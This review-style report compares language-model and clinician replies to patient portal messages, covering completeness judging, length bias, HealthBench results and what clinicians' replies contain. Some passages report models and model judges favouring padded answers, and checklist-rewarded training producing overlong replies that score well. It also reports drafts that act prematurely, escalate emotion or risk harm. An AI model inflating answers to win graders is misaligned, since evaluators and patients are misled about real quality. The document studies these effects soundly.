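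When the judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, it was usually because the answer left out something optional, even though it dealt safely with the main question (50% to 81% of these errors, depending on the scoring method). When they wrongly called an answer complete, they usually hadn't noticed the omission (49% to 77% of these errors). In other cases they noticed it but thought it unimportant.

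Models judge answers much better when they are given specific criteria. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians broke each expected answer into separate criteria, and an automated grader decided whether an answer met each one. Over 1,296 of these decisions, the grader's kappa with the majority of three physicians was 0.86, while each physician's kappa with the other two averaged 0.81. The tasks and models differ from DeLucia and colleagues', so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models can check whether an item is present and are much worse at identifying which items a patient needs. Newer judges than the three DeLucia and colleagues tested may narrow that gap.

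Neither MedExpert nor HealthBench contains real patients' records, so the omissions in both are ones a clinician could notice from the question alone. A judge without a patient's notes could not tell that an answer had ignored a fact in them.

### What the rater can see

Human raters have the same problem when they can't see the patient's record. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024) asked 16 primary care physicians to rate replies without knowing whether GPT-4 or the staff of a New York health system had written them. The physicians saw only the message and the reply, so the researchers removed messages that nobody could judge without outside information, such as a test result or the name of a medicine. They removed 53 of the 112 messages they reviewed for the first survey and 146 of 464 for the second, about a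 third overall.

This exclusion was fair to the raters, who would otherwise have had to guess, but it removed many of the messages for which the record mattered most. On the remaining messages, the model averaged 3.53 out of 5 for information quality, a score that combined accuracy, completeness and relevance. The staff averaged 3.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters cited incompleteness more often for low-scoring staff replies (24 of 39) than for low-scoring model replies (11 of 33). The study is reasonable evidence that the model's drafts covered self-contained questions about as well as the staff did, but it provides little evidence about messages that require checking the record.

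The raters in that study also called 52% of the model's usable drafts personalised, against 38% of the staff's. They could judge whether a reply sounded personal, but they had no record to check whether it used the right facts. They also disagreed a great deal. The intraclass correlation for information quality was 0.11, where a value near 0 means raters hardly agree and 1 means they agree perfectly.

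*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) analysed 201 drafts that Epic's tool had written for primary care clinicians at Ohio State University. Two physicians read each draft alongside the patient's message, but without notes, test results or a medicines list, and assumed that whatever the draft took from the record was correct. They could still see when a draft failed to answer the question, but not which facts in the record it had ignored. They found some fault in the information given in 56 replies to general messages, and 34 of those replies did not address what the patient needed to know.

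Some comparisons did not use patient records. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 195 questions from a public online forum. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that health professionals preferred the chatbot's answers in 78.6% of evaluations, and notes that the questions came without a complete clinical history. The physicians therefore couldn't use a clinician's main advantage, which is knowing details about the patient such as a recent blood test result.

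### Do longer replies look more complete?

The chatbot's answers in the forum study were also much longer than the physicians', which is common. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, the clinicians' reference answers average 94 words, while typical model answers run from 200 to 500. A longer answer may be more complete because it has more chances to include what a rater is looking for, but the rater may also be impressed by its length. These two effects are hard to tell apart.

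*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of clinicians' judgements. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded choices between pairs of answers from 13 models, and the answers they preferred tended to be longer. In the 5,168 comparisons that included ratings of each answer's qualities, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Because length was grouped with completeness, this doesn't show that clinicians preferred length for its own sake. Clinicians also found serious accuracy problems in about 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. The prompts were clinical questions and case descriptions, some with heart tracings to interpret, so the results may not apply to portal messages.

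Models used as judges also tend to favour longer medical answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same question and found that doubling the length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher. Zhao and colleagues varied length directly by asking two models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers. Scores rose by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters. Asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so some of that rise was probably deserved.

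*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives good reason to think that much of the advantage of longer answers comes from covering more of the grading criteria. Judges scored the answers against a fixed list of criteria, and longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But sets of answers averaging about 520 characters scored no better overall than sets averaging about 230 (0.868 against 0.875).

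Without such a list, some judges seem to favour length itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is about language models in general, describes a way to test whether a judge favours length or content. The judge compares an answer with a padded version and, separately, with a shortened one. If it judges by content, it should prefer the original both times. Three of the judge models preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All of them could usually recognise the complete answer when it was paired with a shortened one.

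Some researchers now correct scores for length, which can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a medical model, applies a formula designed for HealthBench. On the harder HealthBench questions, the formula subtracts 7.84 points from a score out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. After the correction, KMed-31B scores 25 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scores 41. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies uncorrected scores of about 42 and 39. KMed-31B is therefore slightly ahead or far behind, depending on how much the extra length matters to the reader.

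Training a model to satisfy checklists can also make its answers longer. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, did this for a model that advises hospital doctors about inpatients. It scored 81% for completeness, against 60% for GPT-5, and its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, against 3,000. The researchers think that the checklist reward pushed the model to list every clinical step. That may suit a hospital doctor, but a tired man reading on his phone could miss the one sentence he needs. None of the four tests would count this against the reply, because they measure what is missing and ignore what is superfluous. (Precision, which does penalise extra text, needs a reference reply.)

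### A study that scored nuance separately

Most of these studies treat patient-specific detail as part of completeness or don't measure it. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) came closer to measuring the two separately in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*. They built MIND, a model that answers from patient education material about the antidepressant escitalopram, and compared it with ChatGPT and with OpenEvidence, a medical model designed for professionals. They asked each model 50 common questions and analysed the 38 that MIND could answer.

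An automated grader scored responses on completeness (whether the response "completely answers the question") and nuance (whether it acknowledges uncertainty and the importance of context).

| | MIND | ChatGPT | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.03 | 3.53 |
| Nuance, out of 5 | 2.74 | 1.89 | 2.66 |
| Average length in words | 84 | 45 | 85 |

All three models scored about a point lower on nuance than on completeness. MIND was clearly ahead of OpenEvidence on completeness but not on nuance.

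The grader may be unreliable. ChatGPT's completeness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.16, so if the grader gave only whole marks, 37 of ChatGPT's 38 answers got a 3 and one got a 4. By the same reasoning, 36 of MIND's answers got a 4. Marks this uniform probably reflect something each model's answers share, such as their length or style. The grader also scored MIND a full point higher than ChatGPT on accuracy, while ten psychiatrists who rated the same answers judged ChatGPT's accurate slightly more often (79% of the time, against 72% for MIND's).

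The psychiatrists' ratings can't separate completeness from nuance, because the researchers combined them under completeness to keep the survey short. The psychiatrists rated MIND's answers complete 70% of the time and ChatGPT's 56%, but they preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were about half as long, in 58% of comparisons.

No clinician wrote answers to the questions, so the study can't show whether a psychiatrist would have scored higher for nuance than the models. Nuance, as the researchers define it, is also different from patient-specific detail. A model can acknowledge that context matters by writing "This depends on what else you take" without knowing any of the patient's medicines. A few of the questions did supply details about a particular patient. In one, the family of a 65-year-old man with heart disease said that he took aspirin, and MIND correctly warned that escitalopram could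 add to his risk of bleeding.

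## How much general explanation models and clinicians give

General explanation is medical information that applies to many patients, such as why radiotherapy causes tiredness or what a blood test measures. Language models usually write more of it than clinicians, and readers usually rate the longer replies higher. The size of the difference depends on the clinic, the model's instructions, and whether readers are scoring the information or the tone.

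### Longer replies and higher ratings

The best-known comparison is the forum study by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a forum on Reddit where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. Each question already had a physician's answer. In December 2022 the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals from a team of five scored each pair of answers without knowing which was which. (All five were also authors of the paper.)

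| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Information quality, mean out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Empathy, mean out of 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Answers that were empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |

The raters preferred the chatbot's answer almost 80% of the time. Length seems to account for part of that, because the share fell to 71% when the physician's answer was longer than the median and to 62% when it was in the longest quarter. But the shortest answers in that quarter had about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168. The researchers therefore never matched the two sides for length, so we can't tell from this comparison which answers raters would have preferred if they had.

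In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) screened 1,089 clinical questions from real portal messages in Stanford's health system, kept 59 messages and removed identifying details. ChatGPT-4 and a GPT model run by Stanford answered the messages, and six clinicians rated the replies. Stanford's model with specially written instructions got the best ratings, so the researchers showed its replies to 30 members of the public alongside the clinicians' original replies.

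The model's replies averaged 1,471 characters, or roughly 245 words, and scored 3.96 out of 5 for satisfaction. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or about 42 words, and scored 3.05. The comparison slightly favored the model because it set the best of several model versions against whatever reply a clinician had sent. The researchers also split 11 messages that raised several topics so that the model could answer one topic at a time.

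Readers were somewhat more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, and about 200 extra characters went with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation in satisfaction. Length made no clear difference for the model's replies, perhaps because a few more sentences may help a 40-word reply much more than a 245-word one. However, the clinicians' endocrinology replies were their longest, at 362 characters, and had the lowest satisfaction score, 2.90.

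Neither study recorded what the extra words were about. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the Reddit comparison with members of the public as raters, and also coded the content of the answers. Its coders found more biomedical information, emotional support, praise for seeking help and encouragement to follow up in the chatbot's answers than in the physicians', and less directive language. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a similar result from an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 100 invented messages from cancer patients. GPT-4's drafts gave more extensive education than the physicians' replies and less direct instruction about what to do.

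The Mayo Clinic researchers had the same impression of their own care team. The evidence about explanation is still limited, because most researchers have counted words and asked for ratings, and some of those words express sympathy instead of explaining anything.

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated newer models' answers to Reddit health questions more favourably than replies that Reddit labelled as coming from physicians on most of ten qualities. More than 90% of ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable on each of nine qualities, and GPT-5 reached that level on seven. At least 45% of ratings of the physician-labelled replies were unfavourable on each of nine qualities.

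### Why these designs cannot credit knowledge of the patient

The physicians on Reddit did not know the people they answered. Both they and ChatGPT had only the question, which averaged 180 words. Martyn Thomas, a professor of IT, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* that neither had the patient's medical history. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge this too, and add that the forum lacked many ordinary kinds of message, such as questions about a person's own test results or treatment plan.

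At Stanford the clinicians did have the record, but the 30 members of the public who read their replies did not, and they were not the patients who had written the messages. Suppose the man who is tired after radiotherapy had received this invented reply: "Yes, that's the injections, as we discussed. Keep the Thursday blood test." It might be exactly right for him, but it would look curt to a stranger, who never heard the conversation it refers to. A design like this can penalise a clinician for relying on what the patient already knows.

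Both studies are therefore good evidence about which replies people like to read, but they don't show whether the model's replies suited the particular patient. The Stanford satisfaction gap of 0.91 points should not be taken as evidence against the clinicians' knowledge of their patients.

Studies of general questions have the same limit by design. For *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, researchers deliberately chose questions about weight-loss surgery that they expected chatbots to answer correctly. The chatbots scored higher than a group of experts on accuracy and completeness, and 426 of their 560 answers (76%) got the top mark. This is a fair test of how well chatbots explain an operation, but none of the questions were about what a particular patient's surgeon had decided.

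### Information quality is less clear-cut than empathy

Results on information and tone are often combined as "quality", but they should be kept separate because raters can prefer an answer overall even when they score its information lower. In the Reddit study, one person had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list with more explanation. The raters scored the physician's information higher, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33.

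*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025, including those of Ayers and Kim. In the four studies that could be combined statistically for empathy, models scored about one standard deviation higher than clinicians (1.02, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 1.60). This is a large effect, although the four results differed a good deal.

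Richter and colleagues did not pool results on information quality, and the individual studies disagree. One of the studies most favourable to language models is *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, in which Armbruster and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to answer, as if it were a physician, 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public. Richter and colleagues report that patients scored GPT-4's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the specialists' answers 2.98, and that physicians also found GPT-4's answers more often correct.

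By contrast, evaluators in a Chinese study of questions from autistic patients rated physicians' answers more useful than ChatGPT's, by 3.54 to 3.40. They preferred the physicians' answers 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%. In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT's answers were more complete than gastroenterologists' but no better overall, and ChatGPT did worse in excerpts from longer consultations.

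Richter and colleagues conclude that, at worst, the models equalled the physicians. Their own account of the Chinese study doesn't support that, and their ten studies leave out one that Hu and colleagues include. In that study, seven dermatologists and three non-physicians compared physicians' and GPT-3.5's replies to 31 real dermatology messages. Both groups mostly preferred the physicians' replies, which also scored higher for accuracy, readability and even empathy.

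Longer answers do not always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians answered real questions about drug treatment in a median of 77 words and ChatGPT in 186, but evaluators rated the physicians' answers higher. The evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer as machine-written, so prejudice could explain some of the difference.

In the repeat of the Reddit study, participants gave higher empathy scores to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them. The highest scores went to chatbot answers labeled as written by a physician.

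Kaur, Budko and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, come closest to holding length constant. They aimed to cover many types of portal message, from test results and referrals to preparing for a procedure, and told GPT-3.5 to write concise replies, "preferably under 150 characters". At the University of Pennsylvania, 49 primary care clinicians scored ten of its replies and ten from real care teams without knowing who or what had written each one.

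| Mean score | GPT-3.5 | Care team |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.94 | 3.81 |
| Medical accuracy | 4.05 | 3.95 |
| Readability | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| Empathy | 3.57 | 3.07 |

The paper prints all 20 replies. GPT-3.5 mostly exceeded its length limit, but its replies average about 43 words, close to the care team's 44. At equal length, the model's advantages in empathy and readability remain, but its advantage in information shrinks to differences that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that much of the model's higher information score in other studies comes from longer replies, and that its tone does not depend on length.

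The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Only two of the patients' messages appear with both a model's reply and a care team's, so the raters were mostly comparing answers to different questions. The researchers sorted the messages by type but did not report scores for each type, and ten replies from each side would have been too few to do so. The study therefore doesn't show which kinds of message a model answers best.

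Putting these results beside the Mayo Clinic's gives a rough picture of how length and ratings go together.

| Study | Clinicians' length | Model's length | Which side did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 52 words | 211 words | Model, on quality and empathy |
| Kim and colleagues | 254 characters | 1,471 characters | Model, on satisfaction |
| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | 77 words (median) | 186 words (median) | Physicians |
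| Kaur and colleagues | About 44 words | About 43 words | Level on relevance and accuracy, model on empathy and readability |
| Mayo Clinic | 132 words | 135 words | Level on completeness, care team on correctness, model on empathy |

In the two studies where the model and the clinicians wrote about the same amount, the model's information was not clearly better. The five studies used different models, patients and raters, so they can't establish a general rule, but anyone who reads that a chatbot "gave better information" should first compare the answers' word counts.

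### Are clinicians just short of time?

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a model can spend unlimited time on a reply while doctors write under pressure. This is plausible because someone typing 40 words a minute needs just over one minute to write 52 words but over five minutes to write 211, about twice as long as a typical reply took in Groningen. However, they did not measure or vary the time anyone had, so the explanation is a guess on their part.

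A better test is to have physicians answer questions outside their normal workload. OpenAI did something like this for HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the result. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create the conversations and scoring criteria. It also had physicians write their own answers, some with a model's answers to work from and some without.

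On HealthBench, physicians who wrote answers unaided scored lowest. Those who could edit answers from September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians' answers, and equalled or beat them on each of the five qualities the benchmark measures, including completeness.

OpenAI cautions that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so the test may suit models better than doctors. The checklist scoring adds to this by favouring longer answers. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that long answers can raise scores artificially, and it now corrects for length with the formula that KMed-31B's developers borrowed. On the full HealthBench, the correction subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. A reply of 254 characters, the average among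 the Stanford clinicians, would therefore gain about ten points. OpenAI introduced the correction with a later benchmark, so the 2025 physicians' scores were not adjusted for length.

It also reorders OpenAI's own recent models.

| HealthBench, September 2026 | Average length in characters | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
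| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first before the correction and last after it. These scores are close to the 59.8 that OpenAI reported for o3 in 2025, when GPT-4o scored 32.0. OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between the best models are noise, and recommends a newer version, HealthBench Professional.

That version provides the most direct evidence about the effect of time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians who wrote answers for it had unlimited time and web access, and they scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside a workspace that OpenAI built for clinicians. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 64.7. These results suggest that lack of time doesn't fully explain why physicians score lower.

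HealthBench Professional is an imperfect test, though. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 conversations in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, a document or a literature search. A doctor's answer to another doctor may differ from a portal reply. No group of physicians answered under a time limit, so the effect of the extra time is unknown. The scoring may also still penalize brief answers, even with its correction for length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that one multi-agent system's answers of under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, while those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68. The short answers had left out points included in the scoring criteria.

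Time pressure probably shortens replies in a busy clinic, but physicians also seem to write briefly without it. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers who could skip any question they had no time for, and their replies still averaged 52 words.

### Completeness and context in HealthBench

HealthBench scores completeness and context awareness separately, so its scores could help show whether models' answers are complete but impersonal. *RubricsTree* (2026) explains that a complete answer covers every side of the question without leaving out important details, caveats or next steps. A context-aware answer adapts its advice to the person's circumstances and any health data they have provided.

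*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) evaluated three recent GPT models with HealthBench's own grading program. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench (All Set)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists the scores by quality.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50.1 | 45.7 | 53.1 |
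| Context awareness | 50.3 | 53.2 | 63.3 |

On these figures, the models do at least as well on context as on completeness, and GPT-5.4 gained most on context. The figures call for some caution because they are second-hand and the study was about eye care, so its "full set" may not be all of HealthBench. The two rows also use different criteria, which may not be equally hard.

HealthBench has no patient records, so a model earns points for context by taking into account details the user mentions, such as a pregnancy or a kidney problem. The scores therefore show only that current models use what people tell them fairly well.

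### Other reasons for the difference

Clinicians may keep replies short because they expect to speak to the patient again. In six of the ten care-team replies that Kaur and colleagues print, the writer arranges or proposes a visit or a phone call. In one, the writer tells the patient that the biopsy was negative and asks them to ring for an appointment to discuss what comes next, leaving the explanation for the visit. The Mayo graders gave a similar reason for their care team's brevity.

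Further contact can't fully explain this either, because the Reddit physicians had no reason to expect it. In 94% of those exchanges, the physician replied only once. But the physicians often sent people to a doctor or an emergency department, and may have assumed that someone there would explain.

It's also possible that clinicians prefer a short reply and think the patient will too. The studies here offer only indirect evidence, since none of them asked the people who wrote the replies why they didn't write more. Physicians helped write HealthBench's criteria, but physicians' own answers did poorly against them. Doctors evidently list more when asked what a good answer should contain than they include when they answer. Either they consider much of that list optional, or they don't think writing it all out is worth the effort.

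The usual explanation for models' thoroughness is that developers train them towards answers that human raters, or other models acting as judges, have scored highly. If those judges like thorough answers, the model learns to be thorough. There is some evidence both that judges prefer such answers and that training can produce them. Clinicians in the largest set of comparisons tended to prefer longer answers, and when Nagar and colleagues rewarded a model for meeting checklists, its answers became much longer than GPT-5's. The *KMed-31B Technical Report*, which describes another medical model, says that training did nothing explicit to limit length, which may be why that model's answers were so long. This evidence makes the explanation reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of raters' preferences on the chatbots that the public uses.

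The length of a model's answers depends partly on its instructions. Hish and colleagues told ChatGPT to stay under 100 words, and it averaged 45, fewer than the Reddit physicians. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked it to use about as many words as the clinician had. Adding guidance on length to the instructions for *MDIA* cut the system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. A finding that models write four times as much as clinicians therefore partly reflects the length instructions that researchers gave or left out.

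The length of clinicians' replies also varies with the setting. Stanford's internal medicine replies averaged 146 characters, perhaps 25 words, about a fifth of the Mayo team's average. This difference among clinicians is larger than the difference between models and clinicians in most of these studies, and nobody has explained it.

### When explanation helps the patient

More explanation seems most useful when it tells patients how to carry out an instruction or helps them understand a word they have just read. On Reddit, a physician told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye that they would probably be fine, that an eye should be flushed after contact with any chemical, and that they could call a poison line. ChatGPT said to rinse the eye with clean water or saline for at least 15 minutes while holding it open. Raters scored the information in ChatGPT's reply 4.00 and that in the physician's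 3.33. ChatGPT's extra detail was general, applying to anyone with bleach in an eye, and someone about to rinse the eye would want to know it.

A reply can contain plenty of explanation and still be hard for patients to understand because of its medical vocabulary. In one of the real replies in Kaur and colleagues' study, the patient was told that a raised white cell count was typically not due to "underlying marrow pathology" and was asked for older "CBC results" from their "PCP". At 74 words, this reply was among the longest of the 20, but many patients would struggle with it. When someone used the word "ptosis" in a question, GPT-3.5 added that it means a drooping eyelid. Explaining terms like this may be why clinicians rated its replies as more readable, though by only 0.37 points.

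Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in plainer language. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and the time doctors needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10. The study compared the rewritten reports with standard ones, which pathologists write for other doctors. Its results therefore show that plain explanation helps patients who would otherwise have none, but not that a model explains better than a nurse.

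Explanation is less useful when it takes the place of a judgement. Another Reddit user described blood after wiping, painful swelling and a bad smell. The physician replied in two sentences that it could be an infected pilonidal cyst (an infected pocket in the skin near the tailbone) and that the person should see a primary care doctor or go to urgent care. ChatGPT also said to see someone soon, then listed haemorrhoids, anal fissure, infection, abscess, cancer and inflammatory bowel disease, describing several of them but never mentioning a pilonidal cyst. The raters scored ChatGPT's information at 4.00 and the physician's at 3.00. The physician may have been wrong, since nobody examined the patient, but a reader of ChatGPT's answer would not know which of the six possibilities, including cancer, was likely.

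General explanation can even ignore what the patient has written. In Kaur and colleagues' study, a patient asked what a natriuretic peptide test was, because the result was "well over the range". GPT-3.5 explained that the heart releases this hormone under stress, and that if levels were higher than normal it could be a sign of heart failure. The patient had just said that they were. Everything in the reply was correct, and it left the patient with the words "heart failure" and a request to make an appointment. (Of the 49 clinicians, 45 guessed that a model had written it.)

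Patients may not be able to tell when a full, confident explanation is wrong. Physicians in Armbruster and colleagues' study judged a few of GPT-4's answers potentially harmful, although fewer than the specialists'. Richter and colleagues report that patients rated those GPT-4 answers as highly as the rest. Hu and colleagues report that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts in the experiment with invented cancer messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. A longer reply contains more statements for a clinician to check before sending it, though it is not necessarily more dangerous.

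Evidence on reading difficulty is mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Readability formulas use word and sentence length to estimate the school grade a reader needs. By these measures, GPT-4's drafts in Small and colleagues' New York study used more complex language than the staff's replies. In a study of breast reconstruction that Hu and colleagues include, the clinicians' answers were easier to read than the chatbots', and asking the chatbots for simpler language helped. In the inflammatory bowel disease study, ChatGPT and gastroenterologists both wrote at about a seventh-grade level. The formulas score how difficult the sentences are, but not how many there are or where an instruction such as "call us today" appears.

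Researchers have hardly tested whether added explanation makes patients more likely to miss an instruction. Every study that Richter and colleagues found looked at a single exchange, none was a randomised trial, and most collected opinions of a reply soon after someone had read it. A trial would have to send patients the same instruction with and without the extra explanation, then compare how many followed it, for example by ringing the clinic, taking a tablet or having a blood test.

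## What clinicians' replies contain that models' replies lack

A nurse replying to a man who was worn out after radiotherapy told him about his hormone injections, his low blood count and a new blood test on Thursday. A model with access to his record could have found the injections and the blood count, but not the test, because she ordered it only after reading his message. Some kinds of patient-specific detail are therefore much harder for a model to supply than others.

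### Four kinds of patient-specific detail

| Kind | Example sentence | Could a model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the record | "Your last blood count was a little low." | Yes, if it receives the right part of the record |
| Knowledge from earlier contact | "You told me you'd rather not take another tablet, so let's try walking first." | Only if someone wrote it down |
| Decisions made for this patient | "We have ordered another blood count for Thursday." | It can suggest a decision or repeat one from the record, but a clinician has to make it |
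| Local arrangements | "The lab on the ground floor takes blood until four, and you don't need an appointment." | Yes, if the clinic has written them down and keeps them up to date |

Early drafting tools received few facts from the record. At Ohio State University, where Lee and colleagues studied Epic's tool, the model received a patient's age, allergies and future appointments for general questions. It received medicines and about three months of test results only for clerical messages, such as requests for a letter. It would therefore have answered a question about tiredness without the patient's blood count.

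Some knowledge from earlier contact with a patient is in the record, in staff notes and old portal messages, and the rest is in people's memories. Lee and colleagues point out that patients' messages often continue conversations that may not have been documented.

Clinicians decide what to ask as well as what to order. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the drug might call for a change in diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. The physician needed only her age, sex and symptom to think of this, so a model could have asked the same question.

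Clinic staff often haven't written down their local arrangements, which makes these hard to include in a model's instructions. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a language model look for errors in drafts from Stanford's portal, and a physician checked 100 of the same drafts. The physician flagged far more violations of clinic workflow than the model did. The researchers attributed this to "tribal knowledge" that clinics sometimes fail to document even internally.

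When the model was also given up to five earlier replies to similar messages, matched by physician and department, its list of errors agreed fully with the physician's for 50 of the 100 drafts, up from 33. It still missed some breaches of local workflow, even when the earlier replies showed the correct procedure, so a model may need to be given local rules explicitly.

### Which communication goals the drafts met

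Lee and colleagues judged 201 of the Ohio State drafts against a framework that medical schools use to teach communication. The framework covers building rapport, gathering information, delivering information, helping with next steps and responding to emotion. Two primary care physicians noted whether each draft had a strength or a limitation in each area. A draft could have both in the same area, or neither if the area was irrelevant.

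| Goal | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 |
| Gathering information | 43 | 60 |
| Delivering information | 43 | 89 |
| Helping with next steps | 73 | 39 |
| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 |

The drafts did best at expressing respect and setting out ordinary next steps, which need little knowledge of the patient. They did worst at delivering information. When one patient asked about donating a kidney, the draft gave information about donating blood. Some drafts also moved to a next step too soon. In one, the model agreed to a blood test the patient had requested, although a clinician would first have needed more history and an evaluation.

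Fifty-three drafts had only strengths, 55 had only limitations and 93 had both.

The physicians also recorded why information fell short, and a draft could have more than one fault. Of the 89 drafts whose information fell short, 58 did not address what the patient needed to know and 32 were wrong about how the clinic worked. Among the 33 clerical drafts with faulty information, eight made unsuitable assumptions about the clinical context and five overlooked something that the patient's message implied both sides already knew.

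The drafts' most common fault was failing to answer the question. Lee and colleagues think that giving the model notes, earlier messages and details of local policy could fix some of the other faults, but that this one would be difficult to correct.

The results on emotion come from few drafts, but another study is consistent with them. *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (Baxter, Longhurst and Millen, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's replies with clinicians' replies to 50 messages that were negative in tone. Hu and colleagues report that the two sets of replies differed in how they related to the patient, in content and in recommended next steps, and that the model's drafts could escalate an emotional exchange.

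The Ohio State study used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The team picked patients' messages for variety, so the counts don't give the rate of each fault in an ordinary inbox. The two physicians who scored the drafts agreed only moderately when they worked separately (kappa of 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones). They judged the drafts against a teaching standard and didn't score any clinicians' replies. A hurried physician might have missed the patient's emotion just as often, so the study doesn't show where the drafts fell short of clinicians' replies.

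### Eight themes in primary care replies

The largest source for a comparison with clinicians is the Dartmouth study by Seegmiller and colleagues. They started with 610,000 primary care portal messages sent between January 2020 and September 2024 at a rural academic health system. From these they assembled 146,000 conversations from 10,105 patients, each pairing a patient's message with a clinician's written reply. They used 144,000 conversations to train models and drew their tests from the remaining 2,000.

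The researchers interviewed physicians and nurses and labelled real replies sentence by sentence to identify eight themes that describe what a good reply contains. A second program, a small language model they had trained for this task, then assigned a theme to each sentence in the clinicians' replies and the models' drafts. The table gives the share of replies that contained each theme, with examples adapted from the paper.

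| Theme | Example | Clinicians | Unadapted small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | You've been doing a great job with your tapering. | 85% | 94% |
| Symptom questions | Has your pain only been in your lower back? | 36% | 2% |
| Medication questions | Have you been taking your amoxicillin regularly? | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | Your iron levels look normal. | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | Let's get you in for a blood test. | 19% | 82% |
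| Logistics | We can only offer telehealth in the state. | 56% | 59% |
| Care coordination | We'll reach out after we receive the results. | 45% | 78% |
| Contingency planning | If you're feeling dizzy, please call triage. | 22% | 18% |

The models' figures are averages for Llama3-8B, Aloe-8B (a medical version of Llama) and Qwen3-8B, which are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. "Unadapted" means that each model received the patient's message, a summary of the record and a short instruction to reply as the patient's doctor. The summary listed age range, sex, current problems, recent diagnoses and medicines, but no notes or test results. The rates do not cover the large commercial models that most patients and clinics use.

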